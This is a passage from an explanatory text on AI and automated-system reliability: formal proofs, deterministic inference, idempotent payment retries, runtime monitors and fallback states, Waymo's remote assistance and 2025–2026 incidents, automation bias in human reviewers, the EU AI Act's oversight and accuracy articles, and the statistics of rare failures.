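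A formal proof goes further by showing that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input. For example, engineers could prove that the total refunded on an order never exceeds the total paid. That removes a whole class of errors, including ones that would appear once in a billion requests, too rarely for any practical number of tests to find. A proof checker, itself a fairly small program, can verify each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

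But a proof covers only what the specification contains. The refund program could satisfy this specification and still pay the wrong customer. If the shop allows returns within 30 days of delivery and someone writes "30 days of purchase" in the specification, a program proven to meet it will apply the wrong rule every time. The proof also assumes that the program's inputs are correct, so it can't establish that the vase arrived broken.

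In the coding-agent experiment, a proof would have caught one fault but might have missed another. The specification was clear about the circle, so nobody could have proved the faulty programs correct. It was ambiguous about how to compare certain angles, and Ron and colleagues found that some programs failed because they implemented a different interpretation from the reference program's. A proof would have required someone to choose an interpretation, but that person might not have chosen the intended one.

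Checking for contradictions can catch some mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and detecting the error doesn't require knowing which. The shop could ask separately whether a request meets the policy and whether it breaks it, and escalate if the model answers yes to both. The check misses consistent errors, and models that rarely contradict themselves can still make many of them.

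### Repeatable output

Setting an agent's temperature to zero makes it always pick the most probable next token. Many developers do this to make the agent more dependable, but the same request can still produce different outputs, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a computer rounds each result to three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total becomes 101.

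A company that serves a model to many users processes their requests in batches. The batch size affects how the chips divide up long sums, and therefore the order in which they add the numbers, which can slightly change the result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changing batch sizes as the main reason outputs vary. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its finding that the problem affects ordinary processors as well as graphics chips.

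The remedy is batch-invariant inference, which performs the sums in the same order whatever the batch size. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Zhu (2025) summarises the lab's test, in which 1,000 identical requests gave 80 different outputs before the change and only one afterwards. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers added the method to their program for running language models. Outputs can still change when an operator splits the model across a different number of chips, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses. A new model version or a changed order record will also change the output, as it should.

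Repeatable output helps engineers find faults, because they can replay a bad refund decision exactly, change one thing and see whether the decision changes. It also gives customers who send identical requests the same answer, though that answer may be wrong. If an agent approves an invalid claim on three runs out of five, making its output repeatable may raise that to five out of five, and the shop would pay more false claims than before.

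Full repeatability also makes voting among copies of one model pointless, since three identical answers to the same prompt contain no more information than one. Meyerson and colleagues used a temperature of zero for the first vote on each step and 0.1 for the rest, to get some variation. They suggest rewording the prompt as a stronger way to avoid repeating a mistake. A shop can have both variation and repeatability by fixing the random seed and prompt wording for each vote in advance, so that it can replay the whole vote.

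### Retries that cannot pay twice

Some failures have nothing to do with the model's judgement. Suppose the refund agent sends a payment request and the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent can't tell whether the money went out. If it gives up, the customer may get nothing, and if it tries again, the customer may be paid twice. If the shop makes 10,000 payments a day and loses one reply in 1,000 after the payment has gone through, retrying without checking would cause 10 double payments a day and use up the shop's whole error allowance.

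Engineers solve this by making the payment idempotent, which means that repeating the instruction has the same effect as giving it once:

1. Before the first attempt, the shop's software creates a unique key for the refund and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the payment instruction.
3. The payment service saves the key and the payment together, so that a crash can't leave one without the other.
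4. If no reply arrives, the software sends the same instruction with the same key. The service recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again.

Every attempt at the same refund must use the same key. If a language model generates a new key for each retry, the service can't recognize the retry as a duplicate, so ordinary code should create the key, for example from the order number and the returned item. The service should reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount. It must also store keys for longer than the agent might keep retrying. If it deletes them after a day, the software should check the ledger for the payment before any later attempt.

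Retries help only with temporary faults, such as a lost connection or an overloaded server. If the agent has misread the policy, running it again will probably produce the same mistake. The software should wait longer after each failure and give up after a few attempts, because thousands of agents retrying at once can keep an overloaded service from recovering.

### Deliberate fault injection

Lost replies are rare enough that ordinary testing may never include one. In fault injection, engineers cause such faults on purpose, usually in a separate copy of the system. For the refund agent, they could let a payment go through, delete the reply, and then check that the ledger shows exactly one payment. They could also deliver the same request twice, return an old version of an order or cut off the model's answer halfway. Rabanser and colleagues used a simple form of fault injection, making 20%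 of their agents' tool calls fail.

Injected faults can also expose common causes of failure. If three models vote on a refund but all read the same order database, one wrong price may lead them all to the same wrong amount. An engineer can plant such a price in a test copy of the database and see whether any check catches it. Comparing the refund with the bank's record of the original payment might catch it, because the bank doesn't use the shop's database.

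The same technique measures how good a check is. Suppose engineers give a verifier 200 wrong refund decisions and it catches 190. It missed 5%, and at that rate four of the agent's 80 routine errors a day would get through. Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, because engineers tend to invent errors of kinds that people already know about. The test should therefore include mistakes the shop's agent has actually made, especially those that an earlier check missed.

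## Runtime monitors and safe fallback states

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system while it works and can block an action or switch control. The fallback state is the condition the system moves to when it can no longer continue safely. A refund can wait while a monitor checks it, but a moving car keeps rolling if the monitor blocks its next command, so something else has to take over the steering and brakes and bring the car somewhere safe.

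### The Simplex design

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design called Simplex for using software that is too complicated to verify. Engineers also use the broader name runtime assurance. In a driverless car it would work like this:

1. A capable controller, such as a neural network, drives the car. Nobody has proved that it is safe.
2. A much simpler controller stands ready. It may only be able to brake in a straight line, but it is small enough for engineers to verify.
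3. Many times a second, a monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still stop the car in time if the capable one stayed in charge until the next check. If it couldn't, the monitor switches control immediately.
4. The capable controller gets control back once the safety margin is comfortably larger than the one that triggered the switch. If the two margins were equal, control could flip back and forth several times a second.

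The proof of safety covers the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, and holds however badly the capable controller behaves. Voting doesn't protect against a mistake that the models share. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

ASTM F3269, the relevant aviation standard, sets out this kind of arrangement for functions too complex to certify in the usual way. It first appeared in 2017 for drones and has covered aircraft more generally since 2021. The developer still has to show that the monitor and recovery controller are good enough for the particular aircraft.

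### When the monitor must switch

Suppose a car travels at speed v, its brakes take effect t seconds after the monitor detects a danger, and the simple controller then slows it at a constant rate a. Its stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a).

The table assumes a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a dry road or 3 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Distance before the brakes take effect | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
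|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 5 m | 15 m | 22 m |
| 72 km/h | 10 m | 50 m | 77 m |
| 108 km/h | 15 m | 105 m | 165 m |

At 72 km/h on a dry road, the monitor has to switch before the vehicle comes within 50 metres of a stationary obstacle. It needs slightly more room because it checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, and the capable controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check, it must switch at about 53 metres.

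Small errors in the switching distance have large effects. If the monitor switches at 40 metres, which is half a second too late, the car hits the obstacle at 36 km/h. If it uses the dry-road distance on a wet road, the car hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h, even though all the software worked as designed.

A backup controller can also take over too late because the computer is slow to run it. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) put monitors and simple backup controllers around untrusted drone flight software and ran it for 104 hours in a simulated city, where the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres. The untrusted software was in control more than 96% of the time, and the backups took over and averted a failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times because the computer did not run the backup soon enough after the monitor switched to it. The researchers believed that a real-time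 operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would avoid these crashes.

### The cost of false alarms

Switching earlier allows for such delays but causes more unnecessary stops. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm on one check in 100,000. At ten checks a second, the car makes a needless emergency stop about every 2.8 hours. If the capable controller would cause a collision once in 10,000 hours, the car makes 3,600 needless stops for every useful one. If one hard stop in 1,000 results in a rear-end collision, the monitor causes between three and four collisions for each one it prevents.

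Requiring three alarms in a row removes most momentary false alarms and delays the switch by only 0.2 seconds, or four metres at 72 km/h. It doesn't help with a cloud of steam that looks solid for several seconds. In that case, the car can brake gently from further away, which gives the driver behind time to react and lets the car continue if the road turns out to be clear.

### The minimal risk condition

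SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls a car's fallback state the minimal risk condition. Its 2021 edition defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3 of the standard's automation scale, the system may rely on a person in the car to reach that condition. At Levels 4 and 5, which include driverless taxis, the system must be able to do so alone.

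The definition is broad enough that a car can meet it by stopping in its lane or by pulling off the road, although these carry very different risks.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can stop or shut down safely when something breaks. A lift is fail-safe because its brakes clamp when the power fails. An aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working well enough to land. A car on a motorway is in between, because it may need working steering, brakes and sensors for another 30 seconds to reach the hard shoulder.

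The longer a backup must run, the more reliable it must be. A backup that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has less than a one in a million chance of failing in 30 seconds, but about a three in 10,000 chance of failing during a three-hour flight to the nearest airport.

Current safety assurance in aviation relies on automated functions handing control to a pilot as a backup, as Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA. With a smaller crew or none, the automation has to deal with more of its own failures.

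### When stopping is dangerous

A car that halts in a junction blocks cross traffic, including ambulances, and a single cause may stop many cars at once. At least a hundred driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars halted in San Francisco streets during a power cut in 2025.

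Staying put on a railway crossing can be the worst choice. On 17 November 2026 a driverless Waymo became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. With the gates down and warning lights flashing, the car reversed through a gate arm to clear the tracks. It damaged the barrier, but there was no report of a train hitting the car. An absolute rule against driving through barriers would have left it on the tracks. Whatever stranded this car, requiring cars to wait until there is room on the far side before they enter a crossing would prevent many similar cases.

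A car that fails to stop for floodwater may be in danger. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt. The car's rule for what to do after detecting the water was wrong on faster roads, so a better sensor would not have fixed the fault. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because of it.

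### The fleet withdrawal of 18 November 2026

Seven months later, a Waymo caused a different problem by stopping for water. At about 10:20 a.m. on 18 November, during a storm in San Francisco, it stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). A passenger elsewhere in the city reported that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half and that it had pulled over about ten times.

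Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 18, 2026, because of heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). The suspension began around 11 a.m. and was still in force at 3 p.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced the number of cars on the road.

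This was abstention by a whole fleet. A single car that meets deep water can reasonably stop, but *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars doing so caused traffic jams. Cars that stay in the depot don't have to judge the depth of the water or find somewhere to stop.

Pausing a service poses the same timing problem as braking, because a company has to withdraw its cars while they can still get off the streets. This pause came about 40 minutes after the car on Oak Street had stopped. The following week, Waymo acted sooner. It suspended the service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe storms and very high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

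An early withdrawal can also be a false alarm. If the storm misses the city, the company loses a day's fares and its passengers lose their transport for nothing. The loss from withdrawing was probably smaller than usual on 23 November, because the city had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel.

### Shared sensors and undefined safe regions

Critics of runtime monitors object that a monitor often depends on the same sensors as the system it checks. If a shared camera misses a lorry, neither the system nor the monitor will react.

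Separate sensors help, but they can still have common-cause failures. Suppose the capable controller misses one obstacle in 10,000, and a monitor with its own radar misses one in 100. If the misses were independent, both systems would miss the same obstacle one time in a million. That rate would rise to about 11 in a million if a tenth of the controller's misses came from heavy spray that also blinds the radar.

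Engineers can also program the monitor to treat a missing or implausible reading as an obstacle instead of an empty road, but in a storm this may stop the car every few minutes. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) include the loss of sensing in bad weather among the things that make an automated car's performance unpredictable. They also argue that when a system's model leaves out something important, the remedy has to come from outside the system. A weather forecast is an example, since it doesn't depend on the car's sensors.

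Safe situations are also hard to define. A monitor in an aircraft can compare the flight path with a map of the terrain, but safety on a city street depends on what cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers do next. Burton and McDermid argue that nobody can fully specify safe behaviour in such surroundings, because what people want from the system is more varied than any explicit specification.

Under ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, developers repeatedly look for conditions that expose a weakness, then improve the design or restrict where and when the car may operate. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the unknown conditions that remain.

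Supporters of runtime assurance can reply that the monitor needs only a set of situations from which the simple controller can certainly recover, not a complete account of safe driving. It can treat everything outside that set as unsafe. This is a good answer for a delivery robot on a fenced site, but on a busy street the set may be so small that a car hardly moves.

Narrowing the operating domain makes the problem easier, because a car that never drives in a flood needs no rule about water depth, but the limit works only if the operator can tell in time that conditions have moved outside it. Waymo tried narrowing the domain after the April accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In May, it still had to suspend service in six US cities after its cars drove on flooded roads, and footage from Atlanta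 showed one in water almost up to its headlights, Semafor reported.

### The fallback state of a software agent

A software agent may not be fail-safe halfway through a task, even though it can usually stop without injuring anyone. Once the travel agent program had cancelled the flight, for example, stopping left the traveller without one. An agent that stops after converting half of a shop's customer records to a new format may leave a website that can't read the other half.

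A good fallback state for an agent is a point where no action is half done and somebody else can take over. Engineers can make such points more common by putting irreversible steps last. For example, a travel program can reserve a new seat before it cancels the old one. Where that isn't possible, engineers can write a compensating action that reverses an earlier step, such as by cancelling a hotel room if the flight booking fails. Compensation is often incomplete, because the hotel may keep a deposit and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

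Sometimes it is safest to finish the current operation before stopping. If the refund agent has paid a customer but not recorded the payment, stopping at once could lead another agent to pay again, so the fallback program should record the payment first.

An agent can also block other programs when it stops. Programs often lock a record while they work so that nothing else can change it, and if an agent stops with an order locked, everyone who needs to change that order has to wait. Locks that expire after a few minutes limit the delay, but the system must then reject any late changes from the agent that held the lock.

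Ordinary code should carry out the fallback, since the model's errors may be why the monitor stopped the agent. Suppose the agent is refunding 10,000 customers for a recalled product and the monitor halts it after 4,000. The fallback program blocks new payments, checks the outcome of any payment still in progress, and saves a list of the 6,000 customers still awaiting refunds.

This orderly stop won't recover money already paid out in error. The loss depends on how many wrong payments go out before the halt, which is the agent's equivalent of stopping distance. At 50 payments a second, a monitor that takes ten seconds to react lets 500 wrong refunds through, or $30,000 at $60 each. Slowing to one payment a second cuts that to ten refunds, or $600, but lengthens the whole job from just over three minutes to nearly three hours.

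## People as the receiving end of escalation

When the fallback program halts the recall refunds, somebody has to decide what happens to the 6,000 customers still waiting. Engineers can treat that person as another component of the system, with a capacity (cases decided per hour), a delay and an error rate. Driverless taxis put particular strain on the people in this role, because a car in traffic can't wait long for an answer and the whole fleet shares one group of staff.

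### Waymo's remote assistance

When a Waymo car is uncertain about something, such as how to get around an obstacle, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car uses or rejects the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They don't watch particular cars between requests, and they don't drive them. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which Waymo had used only in training.

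In a 2026 letter to US Senator Ed Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that human assistants answer a car's request for help in seconds, on average. The car stays in control while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone replies. Many requests are therefore precautions, which do little harm as long as assistants are available.

Waymo stresses how fast its network is. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and the US centres, and 250 milliseconds to or from those abroad. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. The wait for a free assistant can be far longer, depending on how many other cars need help at the same time.

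Outsiders can't tell how close the assistants are to their capacity. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all of them refused to disclose it. Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If the number of assistants had stayed the same, each car would have had to make a third fewer requests to keep the workload constant. McNamara wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially, but gave no figures.

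### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, the assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

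Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area and together made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, according to The Voice of San Francisco. After a public hearing, SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that someone had to retrieve the car by hand in at least 63 cases, about 4% of the total, and that one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

During the blackout, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times about stuck cars, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in assistance requests, which had overloaded the staff who could free the cars, had also slowed the hotline.

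Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. His phrase fairly describes a rule that works for one car but fails for hundreds. Asking before crossing a dark junction is prudent if someone answers within seconds, but if nobody does, the waiting car blocks the road.

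In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car is as automated as its maker claims if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He argues that such a car may belong at Level 3 of the automation scale, where the system may rely on a person, instead of Level 4.

### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

Suppose 100 cars each send a question at the same moment, and 20 assistants are free. Each question takes one minute to answer, so the assistants answer 20 a minute. The last cars get their answers after five minutes, and the average wait is three minutes.

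On a normal day the same 20 assistants could seem like more than enough. Suppose the fleet sends 15 questions a minute on average, at random moments, and each takes about a minute to answer. Under Erlang C, the standard formula for such queues, the average wait for a free assistant is two seconds. At 19 questions a minute, it is 45 seconds. Above 20, the queue keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts.

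A blackout that doubles demand from 15 to 30 questions a minute adds ten cars to the queue every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait ten minutes. When demand falls back to 15 a minute, the assistants can reduce the queue by only five cars a minute, so it takes another 40 minutes to clear.

In a blackout, every car meets dark signals, so the requests arrive together. This is a common-cause failure in which the overloaded component is a group of people. If the requests were independent, a minute with 30 or more would occur about once in 40 hours, and 20 such minutes in a row would practically never happen. A company that planned its staffing from normal days would therefore wrongly conclude that it had enough people.

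Real waits can be longer than calculated here, because stalled cars create more work. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the blackout, and suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays keep growing. The order in which assistants answer requests therefore matters. If ten of the 100 cars are blocking junctions and the assistants answer those first, all ten get an answer within a minute instead of waiting up to five. This needs no extra staff, although the other cars wait slightly longer.

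AI agents may also produce bursts of work for their supervisors, because their errors can cluster. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of coding agents working on five software projects. In a test on 78 sessions containing 52 errors, they predicted errors better when they took account of the agent's earlier errors in the session. The evidence is exploratory, because the error labels were provisional and the researchers had tried other specifications first.

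Yan and colleagues also modelled when a person should take control and when to hand it back, given the burden of supervision and of each handover. In simulations, a policy that used the record of recent errors did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout. Under such a policy, a refund agent might pause after several errors in quick succession instead of treating each one separately. The researchers assumed that the supervisor sees errors promptly.

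### What Waymo changed

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director of product management told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also told the city that it had created a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

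Telling the fleet about an outage replaces hundreds of identical questions with one message. But it also removes a check, because no assistant will be there to notice if a car misjudges a dark junction. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, but Waymo hasn't said how many relied on an assistant's confirmation.

Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to employ more people and be able to bring in many more in an emergency. In the example above, the company would need over 30 assistants to keep up during the blackout, and about half would have nothing to do on a normal day. They would still fall behind if demand tripled.

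Other companies limit the demand or make sure that a late answer does no harm. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and offers fewer cars when necessary. The truck company Aurora requires that a missing answer should not affect the truck's safety, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. If nobody responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is the strongest of these safeguards when the truck can find somewhere to stop, because it works however long the queue is.

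### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were extended, without a crash. Six vehicles passed the bus altogether, four of them before the Waymo. These preliminary facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

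This time an assistant answered, but the answer was wrong. Stopping was correct, and the car would have been safer if it had not requested help.

Waymo and the other companies told Markey that their vehicles reject dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A single case doesn't show how often the safeguard fails. But the safeguard has a weakness, because a car requests help when it is unsure, which is also when it is least able to recognise bad advice.

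The car could treat the answer as evidence rather than as a decision. Suppose it is 90% sure that it is facing an active school bus, and that assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155,

or about 16%. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the probability is below about 1%. A second "No" would lower it to 0.4%, but only if the two assistants' errors were independent. If both are looking at the same unclear picture, they may make the same mistake.

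A simpler rule would let an assistant add caution but not remove it. If the car detected an extended stop arm, it would wait until the arm retracted, even if an assistant told it to go. The car would occasionally wait behind something that only looks like a school bus, and the company would then need another way to get the car moving.

Waymo had changed how its software handled school buses before this case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that made cars set off again after stopping for a bus, because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the assistant's wrong answer. Correcting the car's priorities would not by itself prevent an assistant's mistake.

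Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether that correction was adequate, because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is weak evidence of improvement, because many buses have no cameras to record violations.

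The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and said that the agency's recommendations are not binding. He also said that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and that Waymo had refused. Waymo would have lost some business by pausing, but the assistants' error rate would then have had no bearing on this danger.

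### Vigilance, automation bias and skill loss

A backstop reviewer, unlike a remote assistant, has to stay alert without a specific question to answer. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then rely on people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. For this point, Bainbridge drew on Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, in which people who watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them as time went on.

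Mistakes are also harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in 100 did. If reviewers missed an AI system's errors at the same rates, cutting its error rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, would reduce the errors that get past them only about fivefold, from 1.6% to 0.3% of its outputs.

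Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In an experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid missed 3% of the events they should have responded to, while students with an aid missed 41% of the same events when the aid failed to point them out.

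Experts are less susceptible to automation bias, but they still show it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

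The agent is right on 46% of the hard refund requests. If reviewers saw its proposed decisions and followed them as readily as the inexperienced radiologists did, they would be right on about 47%, and by the cost rule for fallible reviewers the shop would do better to let the agent decide. If they resembled the most experienced radiologists, they would be right on about 62%, and escalation would be worthwhile. Refund requests are not like mammograms, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it is a good reason for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

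Bainbridge also predicted that people would lose the skills they need to take over, because they would rarely practise them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports evidence of this from four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced an AI aid, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the aid. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

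Some people may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without the assistant. A quiz taken soon after one short exercise is weak evidence about years of work, but a company that expects its junior staff to review AI-written code later has reason to be concerned.

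Organisations can counter some of these effects. Airport security systems add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. A shop could plant wrong refund decisions among the real ones for the same purposes, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among approval prompts. It could also have reviewers decide some ordinary requests without the agent to keep them in practice, though both measures take staff time.

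### The dispute over mandatory oversight

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the requirement then does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and show that the planned oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

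In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She objects that after an accident, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. The Austin case could easily go the same way. An assistant gave a wrong answer, and Waymo says in its letter that it immediately decertifies assistants who make mistakes until they have had further training. This may improve the assistants' work, but it doesn't change a design in which one wrong answer can send a car past a school bus.

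Mitchell and colleagues (2026) favour equipping overseers better. For remote assistance, this could mean giving reviewers more time, a clearer view of the scene, or a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus. Such support is sensible when a reviewer lacks information, but less promising when the reviewer has to watch for hours or answer hundreds of simultaneous requests, because the limits are then attention and the number of reviewers.

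Some people value human involvement for reasons besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles a person may have in an automated process, including correcting mistakes, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and being accountable for the decisions. If the agent refuses a customer a refund, the customer may reasonably want to argue with a person, even one who is no more accurate than the agent.

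This kind of accountability requires a person with the time and authority to reverse the decision, but that person doesn't have to inspect every case. Having such a person is also no reason to assume a lower error rate. Green's demand for evidence should apply to any reviewer whom a company counts as a safeguard. The company should measure how many errors the reviewer catches under a realistic workload and use that figure in its calculations.

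### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight and technical reliability in separate articles. Both apply to high-risk systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness.

| | Article 14 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Human oversight | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Main duty | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Design the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life |
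| Treatment of errors | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups |
| Numerical limit | None | None, but the provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions |

Article 14 mentions automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The mammography results suggest that awareness is a weak remedy, since even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. Separate confirmation helps to the extent that those people make different mistakes.

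Article 15 is closer to the idea of designing a system to meet a reliability target, but it doesn't define "appropriate" accuracy. A provider could declare 95% accuracy and not know from the article whether that is enough. Providers must comply with both articles, so they can't substitute accuracy for oversight or the reverse.

An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Driverless cars come under the EU's vehicle-safety legislation instead, although under the Act, the Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI in vehicles.

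The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts.

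## Showing that failures are rare enough

Article 15 requires a provider to state how accurate its system is, and a provider that states 99.9% should have evidence for it. The refund shop needs the same kind of evidence before it lets its agent work alone. How much it needs depends mainly on how rare the failures are supposed to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%, since a system with any higher failure rate would produce a clean record even less often. Taking logarithms gives

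n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

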